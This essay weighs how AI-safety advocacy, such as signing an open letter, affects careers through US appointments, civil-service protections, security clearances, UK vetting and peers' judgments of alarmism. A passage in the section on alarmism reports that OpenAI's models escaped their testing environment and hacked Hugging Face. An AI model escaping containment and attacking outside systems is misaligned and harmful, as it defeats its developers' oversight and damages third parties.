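The administration's view of Anthropic kept changing after Burns left. Even in April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's new Mythos model while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

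The truce ended on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between itself and the administration (*They screwed us*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought that the administration's first priority on AI had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026).

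Asked in an interview a week later whether he still saw Anthropic as a threat to national security, Trump said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe" (Gold, 2026, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. By then Anthropic was saying that CAISI's own researchers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

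Because of these swings, even a candidate who keeps a low profile can't tell which employer will look bad later. Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, more than a year before the Pentagon blacklisted it, when a job there must have looked like an excellent qualification for testing AI models. The swings also suggest that a rejection needn't end a career, since an official who rejects a candidate over a feud may have no objection once the feud is over. By then, though, a job like the CAISI directorship will have gone to somebody else.

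### What opponents search for

Journalists and campaign groups look through candidates' records, as the White House does, and what they find can give a personnel office or a senator reasons to object.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) attacked a hire that Jason Matheny made while he was a White House adviser under Biden. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded, to help write AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

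The Examiner's complaint depends on an indirect link between Buchanan and Anthropic. Buchanan worked at CSET, which got almost all its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic supported those limits. Senator Ted Cruz had made a broader version of the argument in 2024, when he wrote to federal agencies that AI experts on loan from other organisations might be shaping policy to suit those organisations' funders.

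Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that the links don't prove that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

That is a sensible concession, and it leaves the article with little evidence of wrongdoing. But the article shows what a hostile researcher will look for. The documents came from a freedom of information request and concern who paid Buchanan, not anything he had said in public, so keeping a low profile wouldn't have kept them out of the paper.

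The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as internet censorship, examines people's opinions as well as their funding. The foundation's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026) criticised METR, an organisation that tests what frontier models can do, complaining that METR's chief executive had argued for "fringe ideological positions like open borders". It also accused Aviv Ovadya, who had advised an OpenAI programme on public participation, of lobbying for the censorship of Trump on Facebook. The evidence is a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board in which, by the foundation's own description, Ovadya set out alternatives to simply banning Trump or restoring his account, such as holding his posts back for seven days.

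These descriptions come from an opponent and are not a reliable account of what either person believes. Immigration and Facebook have nothing to do with testing AI models. The article appeared while AI companies were discussing whether to let outside evaluators work inside them, which would have given METR more influence. People who want to weaken an evaluator will use whatever they can find, including old opinions on divisive subjects, which are easier to explain to voters than a flaw in a test.

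Attacks of this kind also come from a candidate's own side. Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, recalls that Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser in 2024 caused a row over Krishnan's support for skilled immigration. Krishnan still stayed until the middle of 2026. He had Trump's backing and didn't need Senate approval, so his critics could only try to change Trump's mind.

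This suggests that the student should worry less about signing one careful letter on AI and more about what else she has said publicly. If she wants to be a neutral tester of AI models, a joke about a president or a post about the border may hurt her chances more than a statement about AI risk would, without helping to reduce that risk.

### Campaigners whom presidents chose

In fields other than AI, presidents often pick advocates for senior jobs. Four well-known nominees had advocacy records that mattered in the disputes over their appointments, and only two of them got the job.

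Gigi Sohn co-founded Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet. Biden nominated her to the Federal Communications Commission in 2021. Republicans pointed to her old tweets criticising Fox News and said she couldn't regulate broadcasters fairly. She had three committee hearings and withdrew in March 2023 without a vote by the full Senate.

David Chipman spent about 25 years as an agent of the bureau that enforces federal gun laws, then a few years as an adviser to Giffords, a gun control group. Biden nominated him to lead the bureau in 2021. Despite his long experience there, his advocacy left him with too little support in the Senate, and Biden withdrew the nomination that September.

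Lina Khan became famous as a law student for a 2017 article which argued that American competition law had failed to deal with Amazon's power. In June 2021 the Senate confirmed her to the Federal Trade Commission by 69 votes to 28, and Biden made her its chair. Her writing helped her get the job, but within weeks Amazon and Facebook had both used it to argue that she had prejudged cases about them and should stay out of those cases.

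The last case is most like the student's letter. In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, a professor at Stanford, co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against Covid lockdowns. Francis Collins, who then ran the National Institutes of Health, dismissed Bhattacharya and his co-authors as fringe in an email. Different people were judging the letter when Trump later nominated Bhattacharya to run the same agency, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 53 votes to 47.

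All four nominees had a president who liked what they stood for, and their advocacy probably helped them get nominated. Whether they were confirmed depended mostly on the Senate. It was evenly split in 2021, so Biden needed Democrats to stay united behind Chipman, and Sohn faced much the same problem. Khan could appeal to Republicans who distrusted large technology companies. Bhattacharya had almost no support from Democrats but didn't need their votes.

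These cases may make advocacy look more useful than it is, because they include only campaigners who were nominated. A president who disliked Khan's article would never have picked her, and nobody would have written about it. Most jobs the student might want also don't require a Senate vote. And Bhattacharya had a professorship while the leaders of his field disapproved of him, whereas a 24-year-old would need another source of income.

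### Whether AI risk belongs to a party

Whether a warning about AI counts as partisan depends partly on who has acted on it. Biden's main AI policy was a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it within days of returning to office. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Experience that had clearly been an advantage at the institute in 2024 now required some explanation.

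Jason Green-Lowe, who lobbied both parties for the Center for AI Policy, thinks this hostility was fairly shallow. In his experience, Republican staffers in 2025 disliked regulation in general, wanted to distance themselves from Biden and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's official position, but they weren't against reducing catastrophic risks from AI. He thought advocates had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported, and he wanted them to insist on co-sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed.

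Green-Lowe was an advocate describing his own meetings, and staffers may be politer to a visiting lobbyist than about a job applicant. But polling is consistent with his account. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. This suggests that a Republican office could hire someone known for worrying about AI without upsetting its voters, though the question covers everything from lost jobs to fake videos and doesn't show that both parties worry about extinction. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make CAISI permanent.

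If Republican staffers take their cue from the White House, as Green-Lowe suggests, then its current position matters a good deal. Trump is at the top of the political personnel system, and Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* in mid-September 2026 that he had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Within a week of that article, Trump had said he would appoint an AI czar. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) saw this as an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity and expected little to change. At the end of the month, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

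By November the White House was taking AI risk more seriously, at least in its public statements. It told the Associated Press that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. So an applicant who talks about dangerous AI systems is no longer raising a subject the administration refuses to discuss. But if she has publicly demanded binding limits on AI companies, she still wants stricter rules than the administration does, and a personnel office could reasonably wonder whether she would defend a voluntary pact.

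Political screening may also be extending to career staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the testing unit to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will politicise the unit's findings, while others think it could bring the unit more attention and money. If the arrangement lasts, political officials may take an interest in a researcher's old posts even if the civil service hired her on merit.

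### Waiting for the other party

A record that one administration likes and another dislikes may be worse than no record, depending on whether the candidate can choose when to apply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with no advocacy record has a 10 per cent chance of a political appointment under either party. A strong public record raises her chance to 14 per cent under a sympathetic president and lowers it to 2 per cent under a hostile one. If she can apply only once and the two kinds of president are equally likely, her chance is 8 per cent, so the record hurts her. If she can wait for a sympathetic president, her chance is 14 per cent and the record helps.

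But waiting for a friendlier government could take four or eight years. People who expect the decisive choices about AI to come sooner can't rely on waiting, so Filan's advice about small donations makes most sense for them. They are also often the people who feel most strongly that they should speak now.

The wait is shorter in Congress. Democrats will take control of it in January 2027, while Trump is still president, and the majority party fills more of the committee jobs. Some Democrats have been complaining that the administration is too deferential to technology companies. For at least a year or two, having signed "Pacing the Frontier" could help the student get a committee job but hurt her chances at the White House.

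## Security clearances, background checks and impartiality rules

If the graduate student applies to test models at CAISI as a career civil servant instead of waiting for a friendlier president, officials may have to make three separate vetting decisions about her. Advice about such jobs often treats vetting as a single step. Applicants confuse the decisions so often that RAND (2026), a research organisation, published a reference sheet to explain the process.

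A manager compares an applicant's qualifications with those of other candidates and decides whether to offer her the job. The agency decides whether her character and conduct make her suitable for public employment. The grounds for finding someone unsuitable have long included crime, dishonesty, misconduct in an earlier job and lying in the application. If the job involves classified information, or someone in it could otherwise damage national security, a vetting officer also decides whether she is a security risk.

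According to the Office of Personnel Management, agencies normally use the background form for low-risk jobs only after making a conditional offer. So if an applicant for such a job never hears back, a background investigator almost certainly had nothing to do with it.

### Political affiliation in career hiring

Federal law forbids agencies to choose career civil servants by political affiliation or to penalise conduct that doesn't affect anyone's performance at work, though they may consider criminal convictions. The rule on conduct should protect someone who signed a letter about AI, but the rule on political affiliation may not. In *Mastriano v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1983), a federal appeals court interpreted a similar ban, on dismissing new employees for "partisan political reasons", as covering affiliation with a party or candidate. Signing an AI statement that both Steve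 Bannon and Susan Rice signed is weak evidence of affiliation with either party, so a signatory could invoke that protection less easily than someone who donated to a Democrat.

In 2025 the Trump administration began asking applicants for career federal jobs to write an essay on how they would advance one or two of the president's executive orders or policy priorities that were significant to them. *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* (Common Dreams) reported that more than 70,000 job postings included the question. The jobs ranged from crane operator to nuclear materials courier, according to *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (News, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management called the question optional and said that agencies couldn't base hiring decisions on political beliefs. In September 2026 a federal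 judge, George O'Toole, blocked the question because it probably violated applicants' right to free speech. But he refused to stop agencies from using answers they already had, so an essay that criticised Trump's AI policy might still hurt the applicant's chances.

Hiring on merit also protects her less if a later boss can easily fire her. In February 2026 OPM finalised the rules for Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career jobs that influence policy, and removed the usual dismissal procedures and appeals for people in it. On 3 June Trump moved nearly 8,000 posts into the category, including some that deal with AI (FedScoop, *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*). People already in those posts changed status the same day, according to a memo from OPM's director (Kupor, 2026, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*).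 Almost all the posts are at GS-15, the top ordinary civil service grade, or above (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*). A newly hired tester at CAISI would probably be too junior for the category, but someone who rose to lead a team might not be.

Trump's order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, still requires agencies to fill these jobs on merit, not political affiliation. Kupor also promised that there would be no loyalty tests. But the employing agencies will now enforce the ban on political discrimination in these jobs, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026). An official who believed that her agency had fired her over an old letter would have to complain to that same agency.

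Schedule Policy/Career may grow. Wagner's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026) reports that by August agencies were advertising some vacancies as already in the category or planned for it. The policy also faces lawsuits. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, argues that the government is stripping career staff of protections that Congress gave them. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) suggests that the success of such challenges could depend on how OPM and the agencies carry out the policy, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't treat the president as an agency.

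The administration has separately claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, allows it to fire protected employees. In October, Judge Jesse Furman found that such firings violated civil service law and the separation of powers, and in December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge pursue a similar challenge (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

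The Hatch Act restricts what people do once they are federal employees, so it doesn't penalise anything they did before. It covers activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan candidate or a partisan group. Employees can't do this at work, ask for political donations or use their official authority to influence an election. Most may campaign for a candidate in their own time, though the law is stricter for some, including FBI and intelligence staff. Calling for AI regulation isn't partisan in this sense, so a tester at CAISI could probably sign an open letter on AI at home without breaking the Act. Ethics rules would still limit her use of her job title, and her managers might reasonably object if the letter attacked a company whose models she was testing.

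### The clearance guidelines

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch. Clearance decisions follow the Director's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called Directive 4. Five of the 13 guidelines could affect someone with an advocacy record.

| Guideline | What can raise a concern | Advocacy that might do so | What helps the applicant |
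|---|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance | Support for sabotage, terrorism or sedition; sympathy with people who use illegal means to influence government | Belonging to a group that blockades government offices | She left on learning of its unlawful aims, or it was long ago |
| B: Foreign influence | Foreign ties that create a conflict of interest or a heightened risk of pressure | Close work with foreign campaigners or funders | Casual contact, a low-risk country, strong ties to the United States |
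| E: Personal conduct | Dishonesty, breaking rules, leaking an employer's information, secrets that expose her to pressure | Hiding an arrest, or giving a reporter an AI company's documents | She corrected a false answer promptly, or the conduct was minor or long ago |
| J: Criminal conduct | Evidence of a crime, even without a charge; a pattern of minor offences | Repeated arrests at sit-ins | Time without another offence, a good work record |
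| L: Outside activities | Work for foreign organisations, or for anyone who publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology | Volunteering for a campaign group while holding a clearance | The security office sees no conflict, or she stops when told to |

Lawful advocacy is not a ground for refusing a clearance. The word "advocacy" appears in Guideline A only in connection with sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism and sedition, none of which covers asking Congress to ban superintelligence. But the guidelines don't expressly protect political opinions either. They prohibit discrimination based on race, religion, sex and several other characteristics, but not political affiliation.

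Guideline A also covers more than violence, including sympathy with organisations that use "any other illegal or unconstitutional means" to influence federal, state or local government. Read literally, that could apply to a law-abiding member of a group whose other members block the entrance to the Commerce Department. Guideline L is broader still, because it covers work for organisations that publish on defence or foreign affairs, as almost every think tank in Washington does. In practice its purpose is to prevent conflicts of interest and leaks, so it matters mainly for work an applicant wants to continue after getting the clearance.

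An adjudicator, the official who makes the decision, must weigh all available, reliable information about the applicant, good and bad. This is called the "whole-person concept". Its nine factors include the seriousness of the conduct, how recent it was, the person's age at the time, her motive and the chance that she will do it again. The adjudicator must still resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An adjudicator can also recommend a clearance with a warning, or with conditions such as extra monitoring.

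### What applicants have to disclose

Applicants for sensitive jobs have long filled in the SF-86, OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). The government is replacing it with a Personnel Vetting Questionnaire that merges several forms. The White House budget office approved the new form in late 2023 (Federal News Network, *Goodbye SF-86?*, 2024), but its internal rollout began only in April 2026 (Performance Accountability Council, *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*, 2026). In May 2026, the Pentagon agency that runs most federal background investigations, DCSA, was still referring contractors to either form (DCSA, 2026).

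The section of the SF-86 on associations covers terrorism, the violent overthrow of the government and groups that use force to stop people exercising their rights. Applicants don't have to list petitions, lawful protests, party membership or donations. They do have to list ten years of jobs, so a year working at a campaign group will appear. They must also report arrests, charges and convictions, including arrests where prosecutors later dropped the case. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, this requirement generally goes back seven years, with exceptions such as felony charges, which have no time limit.

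The SF-86 therefore requires much less disclosure of ordinary advocacy than the Obama White House's questionnaire for political appointees did, and the student wouldn't have to list her letter on it.

An investigator may find the letter anyway. Security Executive Agent Directive 5, *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), lets agencies look at an applicant's public social media once she has signed a release. Agencies don't have to run these searches, according to ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016). Posts that people can read by paying for a subscription would count as public. Investigators can't ask for her passwords, send her a friend request or have someone else send one. They may collect only information relevant to the clearance guidelines, and an agency can't refuse a clearance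 solely because of an unverified post. These limits don't apply to a hiring manager who searches for her name online before the interview.

### Why a false answer can be worse than an arrest

An applicant who hides a minor arrest usually makes her position worse. The adjudicator may well forgive an arrest from several years ago, but a lie on the form is recent and calls into question her honesty, the quality that matters most in someone who handles secrets. Under Guideline E, refusing to give full and truthful answers will normally lead to an unfavourable decision. Lying on the form can also be a crime. An older edition of the OPM form warns that knowingly concealing a material fact is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and that agencies generally refuse clearances to people who deliberately falsify their answers.

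An honest omission from the form is treated differently from a deliberate one. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals handles disputed clearances for defence contractors' staff. In ISCR Case No. 03-09483 (2004), its appeal board explained that an omission doesn't by itself prove intent to deceive, so the judge must look at all the evidence of the applicant's state of mind. Someone who forgot a citation from a march can explain that, and she will be in a stronger position if she corrects the form before an investigator confronts her.

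Keeping advocacy private isn't automatically safer in the clearance process, even when nobody has lied. Guideline E covers activities that could damage a person's standing if others found out about them, because a foreign intelligence service might use them to put pressure on her. In principle, this could be a problem for someone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously, if she was afraid of her employer's reaction, but not for the named signers, whose signatures are already public. Such a case would be unusual, and the anonymous signer could largely solve the problem by telling the investigator.

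### Three invented applicants

Alice signed "Pacing the Frontier" under her own name at 25. At 30 she applies to CAISI for a job that needs a clearance. Her signature isn't a ground for finding her unsuitable, none of the clearance guidelines covers it, and the SF-86 doesn't require her to mention it. If an investigator asks about it, she should tell the truth. Her main risk comes earlier, when the hiring manager decides whether she can test AI companies' models fairly. The manager can't lawfully reject her for her party affiliation, but he can choose a candidate he considers more impartial, and she would find it very hard to prove that he passed her over because of the letter.

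Ben worked for two years at a Washington campaign group that got a third of its money from a British foundation. He spoke every month to one of the foundation's staff, who lives in London. He must list the job on his security clearance form. He may also have to list the London contact, because applicants must report close or continuing contact with foreigners to whom they are bound by ties such as influence, common interests or obligation. If he isn't sure, he should list her.

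The adjudicator has to decide whether Ben's own ties create a conflict of interest or make him easier to pressure; foreign money alone doesn't disqualify him. Britain is a close ally and he has left the job, so refusal seems unlikely. If the money had come from a foundation linked to the Chinese government, his two years in the job could be a serious problem. It would also matter whether the funder had directed his lobbying, because people who do political work in the United States at a foreign organisation's direction may have to register with the Justice Department. Ben ought to find out who paid for his work before an investigator asks him.

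At 22, Clara sat down in the lobby of an AI company, refused to leave and was convicted of misdemeanour trespass. She paid a $200 fine. At 27, she applies for the same job as Alice. Agencies generally can't ask about her criminal record before a conditional offer, although there are exceptions for sensitive jobs. After the offer, the conviction is relevant to both her suitability and her clearance. One minor offence when she was young, followed by five years without another, probably wouldn't stop her. Three arrests would be much harder to explain, because Guideline J treats a pattern of minor offences as a concern even if none would matter on its own.

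The target of Clara's protest matters too. If she had blocked a government building to change federal policy, an adjudicator could also raise Guideline A. Her attitude now may matter even more. Clara broke the law for what she considered an unselfish reason, and motive is one of the nine factors, but the guidelines don't specify whether a political motive should help or hurt her. If she says she would do it again, her honesty may be admirable, but it also tells the adjudicator that she expects to break the law when her conscience requires it, which is a reason to worry about trusting her with secrets.

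If Clara waits until she is 30, the conviction will fall outside the seven-year period on the form, but the guidelines have no such cut-off and an investigator could still find it. She may not fare better with private employers. In October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission revoked 2012 guidance that had discouraged employers from considering arrests and convictions, according to the law firm Littler's newsletter, *Policy Week In Review* (2026).

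All three would have limited recourse if an official used discretion against them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the substance of a refusal. Presidents can also intervene directly. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, in a memorandum that criticised him for denying that the 2020 election was rigged. Krebs was far better known than Alice, so his case is weak evidence of how an ordinary adjudicator would treat her, but it shows that the written guidelines don't fully protect lawful speech.

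### Britain

Civil servants at the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality means judging each case on its merits and serving governments of different parties equally well. Civil servants may hold any political views, but they must not let those views determine their advice, and they must behave in a way that present and future ministers could trust.

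The Code applies to current civil servants, and the law requires departments to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, so Alice's letter wouldn't disqualify her in Britain either. An interviewer could still ask how she would carry out a policy she had campaigned against, and she would need a convincing answer.

British civil servants have less freedom to campaign than their American counterparts. The restrictions on their political activity cover public speeches and articles on matters of national political controversy, even if they mention no party. Senior staff can't take part in such activity at national level, and many junior staff need permission. If AI regulation became a major dispute between the parties, a British civil servant who signed a letter demanding it could be breaking these rules, even though an American official who signed the same letter would have complied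 with the Hatch Act.

Officials have sometimes taken impartiality too far. In 2023 the organisers of a government conference on chemical weapons withdrew their invitation to Dan Kaszeta, a weapons expert, because he had criticised the government on social media. The government later apologised.

Vetting in Britain depends on what the person will have access to:

- The Baseline Personnel Security Standard is the basic check for civil servants. It covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions, which are those that the law still requires people to disclose.
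- A Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work close to public figures or have access to places or information that terrorists could use. It includes spent convictions and a search of the Security Service's records.
- A Security Check allows regular access to secret material, and adds a review of credit history.
- Developed Vetting allows regular access to top secret material. It adds a detailed interview, a closer look at the person's finances and enquiries with people who know her.

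Clara might not have a conviction in England, where simply refusing to leave private property is usually a civil matter. But trespassing to disrupt a lawful activity is a crime. If a court had fined her for that, the conviction would normally be spent after a year and no longer appear in the baseline check, but it would still appear in any higher one. Ben's vetting officer would have to consider his foreign contacts, as in the United States.

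British policy excludes from sensitive work anyone involved in attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". Asking Parliament to pass a law is political but hardly undermines parliamentary democracy. Vetting officers still have to decide where persuasion ends and undermining begins. Job applicants have little chance to contest that judgement because, unlike existing staff who lose a clearance, they can't eventually appeal to an independent panel.

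## Alarmism, and how research employers and peers judge people who campaign

The written guidelines that vetting officers follow do not mention alarmism. Research employers have no such guidelines when they choose between candidates, and may well wonder whether someone who has campaigned on AI risk tends to exaggerate.

An employer could worry that the campaigner's warning will prove wrong and that people will remember who gave it. The employer could also worry that she has committed herself so firmly in public that she can no longer weigh new evidence fairly. That would be a serious fault in someone whose job is to test AI models, even if she is right about the danger.

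### If the disaster doesn't come

By late 2023, prominent scientists and the heads of several AI companies had warned that AI could cause human extinction. A note of caution circulated that year among people who shared their concern. On this view, AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, but press coverage made it sound imminent. If AI developed slowly, the public would see its benefits along with some ordinary harms, and by 2028 the scientists and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look silly. People would remember the warning the way they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on how economic growth might run into the planet's physical limits. The real danger would only then be getting close, but nobody would want to hear about it again.

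Critics answered that AI would keep doing impressive things even if progress was slow, so few people would decide there had never been anything to worry about. But impressive products could also reassure people. Someone who uses a helpful AI every day without coming to harm has little reason to expect a catastrophe, and may resent the people who wanted to slow the technology down.

By late 2026, the forecast of embarrassment in 2028 looked unlikely to come true. Someone who warned in 2023 that companies might lose control of their systems doesn't look silly now. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. METR's report on the incident laid the groundwork for "the first great national panic over AI safety", in the words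 of *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

These events don't refute the note, which described what would happen if AI developed slowly, but they make that scenario look much less likely. They also don't settle the most extreme warning, that AI will kill everyone, because a hack shows only that a developer failed to contain its systems.

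They also don't help an advocate whose own forecast failed. If she wrote in 2023 that AI agents would be breaking into companies by the end of 2024, she was wrong about the date, and a hiring manager can quote the prediction back to her. The note's advice would have protected her. It recommended saying that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, that it may well take more than a decade, and that some preparation has to start now anyway.

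Attaching probabilities to forecasts lets readers judge the forecaster more fairly, but only if they understand the probabilities. Suppose a researcher publishes 20 forecasts of AI accidents, gives each a 10 per cent chance, and none happens. If her probabilities were right and the accidents were independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing none (0.9 to the power of 20), so her record is only weak evidence that she exaggerates. If she had given each accident a 50 per cent chance, the chance of seeing none under the same assumptions would be less than one in a million. An employer who remembers only "20 warnings, no accidents" would treat the two records alike.

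Warnings of extinction are especially bad for a reputation, because no one would survive to give the author credit for being right. If extinction doesn't happen, people may call the warning a false alarm, even if its author gave it only a 10 per cent chance. They may say the same of a warning that helped prevent the disaster.

### What the 2026 letter changed

"Pacing the Frontier" kept gaining signatures after its launch in July 2026. One signer, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the frontier companies. With that many signers, colleagues are unlikely to see an AI researcher as a crank for warning about AI.

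The letter was also carefully mild. A safety researcher at one of the companies had earlier said it would be shocking if even 50 employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own employer, to stop. More than 1,000 signed "Pacing the Frontier", but they asked only for the means to slow AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the mildness explains much of the letter's success. People could sign without believing that it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of how bad the risks are.

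The Straits Times misses that distinction and describes the letter as a call for an industry-wide slowdown, and Hindustan Times says much the same. A signer may therefore have to explain in an interview that she asked the government to create a way to slow AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Several of the companies' leaders went further than she did. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported him. The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. A manager at one of their companies would find it awkward to reject an applicant as an alarmist for a view the company's leader shares. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg want to press ahead, so a signer who works at Meta faces more risk than one at Anthropic.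 Being wrong in public is also riskier for a graduate student than for an executive.

### What climate scientists feared from their colleagues

Members of the public in the credibility experiments were fairly tolerant of scientists who proposed policies. Other scientists may be less tolerant, and they review an applicant's papers.

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 climate scientists, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Forty-one did climate research, and the other six mainly helped researchers communicate it. The interviews took place between April and August 2018 and averaged 70 minutes. The team labelled the ideas in the transcripts line by line, then grouped the resulting 191 labels into a few basic concerns.

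Some interviewees thought advocacy could bias a scientist's results, or make people suspect that it had. Some also feared that advocates abuse their authority, for example when an expert on ice sheets gives her opinion on taxes and the audience can't tell that she has left her subject. Others saw speaking out as a duty. Some of them wanted to correct politicians who misused research, and some compared a silent scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient about a cancer.

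They mainly feared losing the trust of other scientists. One said that a scientist needs the community's support to succeed, at least at first. Others worried that people would tar them "with the same brush" when a colleague spoke out. Leicht has the same fear about AI safety, on a larger scale.

One interviewee recalled a senior figure in the field publicly attacking a group of them, without naming anyone, and saying that they wanted fame and didn't know what they were talking about. Others said that fellow scientists had accused them of unacceptable advocacy or of helping climate sceptics. Many of the younger interviewees wanted to do more advocacy but feared it would harm their careers, and some planned to wait until they had a reputation for sound science. One interviewee said that younger scientists get no credit for advocacy and often suffer for it.

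Most of the experiences that Messling and colleagues quote involve harsh words, and none clearly involves a lost job or a refused grant. The team chose interviewees deliberately and found more through people it had already approached, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. They are better evidence of why scientists stay quiet than of what happens to scientists who speak out.

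Staying quiet didn't always protect scientists from suspicion either. One said that people had taken silence on these topics as support for the other side. Another said that studying how much climate change contributed to particular events can itself look like pushing an agenda. The graduate student might meet the same suspicion for spending five years measuring how well AI models can hack, even if she never signed anything.

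One interviewee thought that an activist loses some objectivity but can still do valid science. An employer can check this better than a voter can, by reading the science. Messling and colleagues point out that peer review filters out some biased papers, while nothing similar exists for public statements. If a campaigner has published a test in which a model turned out to be less dangerous than she had claimed, employers should give that considerable weight. They should apply the same check to people who have publicly promised that AI is safe, or who own shares in a company that makes it.

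### Why Oak Ridge fired Rose Abramoff

Rose Abramoff was an associate scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government lab. In December 2022 she and Peter Kalmus, another climate scientist, climbed on to the stage at the American Geophysical Union's conference in Chicago. They unfurled a banner that read "Out of the Lab & Into the Streets", according to Sierra Club's *Meet Rose Abramoff, Climate Scientist Turned Climate Activist* (2024).

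The Union expelled both scientists from the conference, withdrew the research they had presented and began a misconduct inquiry, as Abramoff wrote in an essay that ZNetwork reprinted. It also reportedly complained to their employers, according to Senator Markey's office. Oak Ridge fired Abramoff on 3 January 2023.

Abramoff said the laboratory gave two reasons for firing her: she had misused government resources by doing something personal on a work trip, and she had broken its code of business ethics and conduct. She added in Truthout's *This scientist was fired by the US government* that there was also language about maintaining the laboratory's credibility and reputation. The stated grounds were therefore the protest and the work trip, not her opinions about the climate.

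The timing fits this explanation. WUNC's *For her climate protests (and arrests), a scientist loses her job* (2023) reports that police had arrested her three times, once that November after she chained herself to a fence at Charlotte's airport, but Oak Ridge fired her only after the conference. If she had unfurled the same banner on a day off and at her own expense, the laboratory would have had only one of its two reasons for firing her.

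Oak Ridge would still have had its rule about reputation, which can cover almost anything. It would probably not have fired Abramoff for interrupting lunch with a banner praising its research, so the banner's message may have mattered. Employers also use their discretion differently. Kalmus did the same thing on the same stage, and Heated's *What really happened at AGU?* still described him as working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory after Abramoff had lost her job.

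Her peers were kinder than the interviews might suggest, though their support didn't get her job back. Heated reports that more than 2,000 scientists signed a letter objecting to the Union's actions. A year later she and Kalmus returned to the conference as panellists, and over 200 people filled the room for a discussion of the Union's links with the fossil fuel industry.

Scholarly writing has led to a similar dispute. In 2014 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, fired the political scientist James Doyle after he published an article debating the value of possessing nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Ernest Moniz asked to intervene in firing* (2014) reports that the Federation of American Scientists believed the firing was retaliation, although it followed a procedural dispute.

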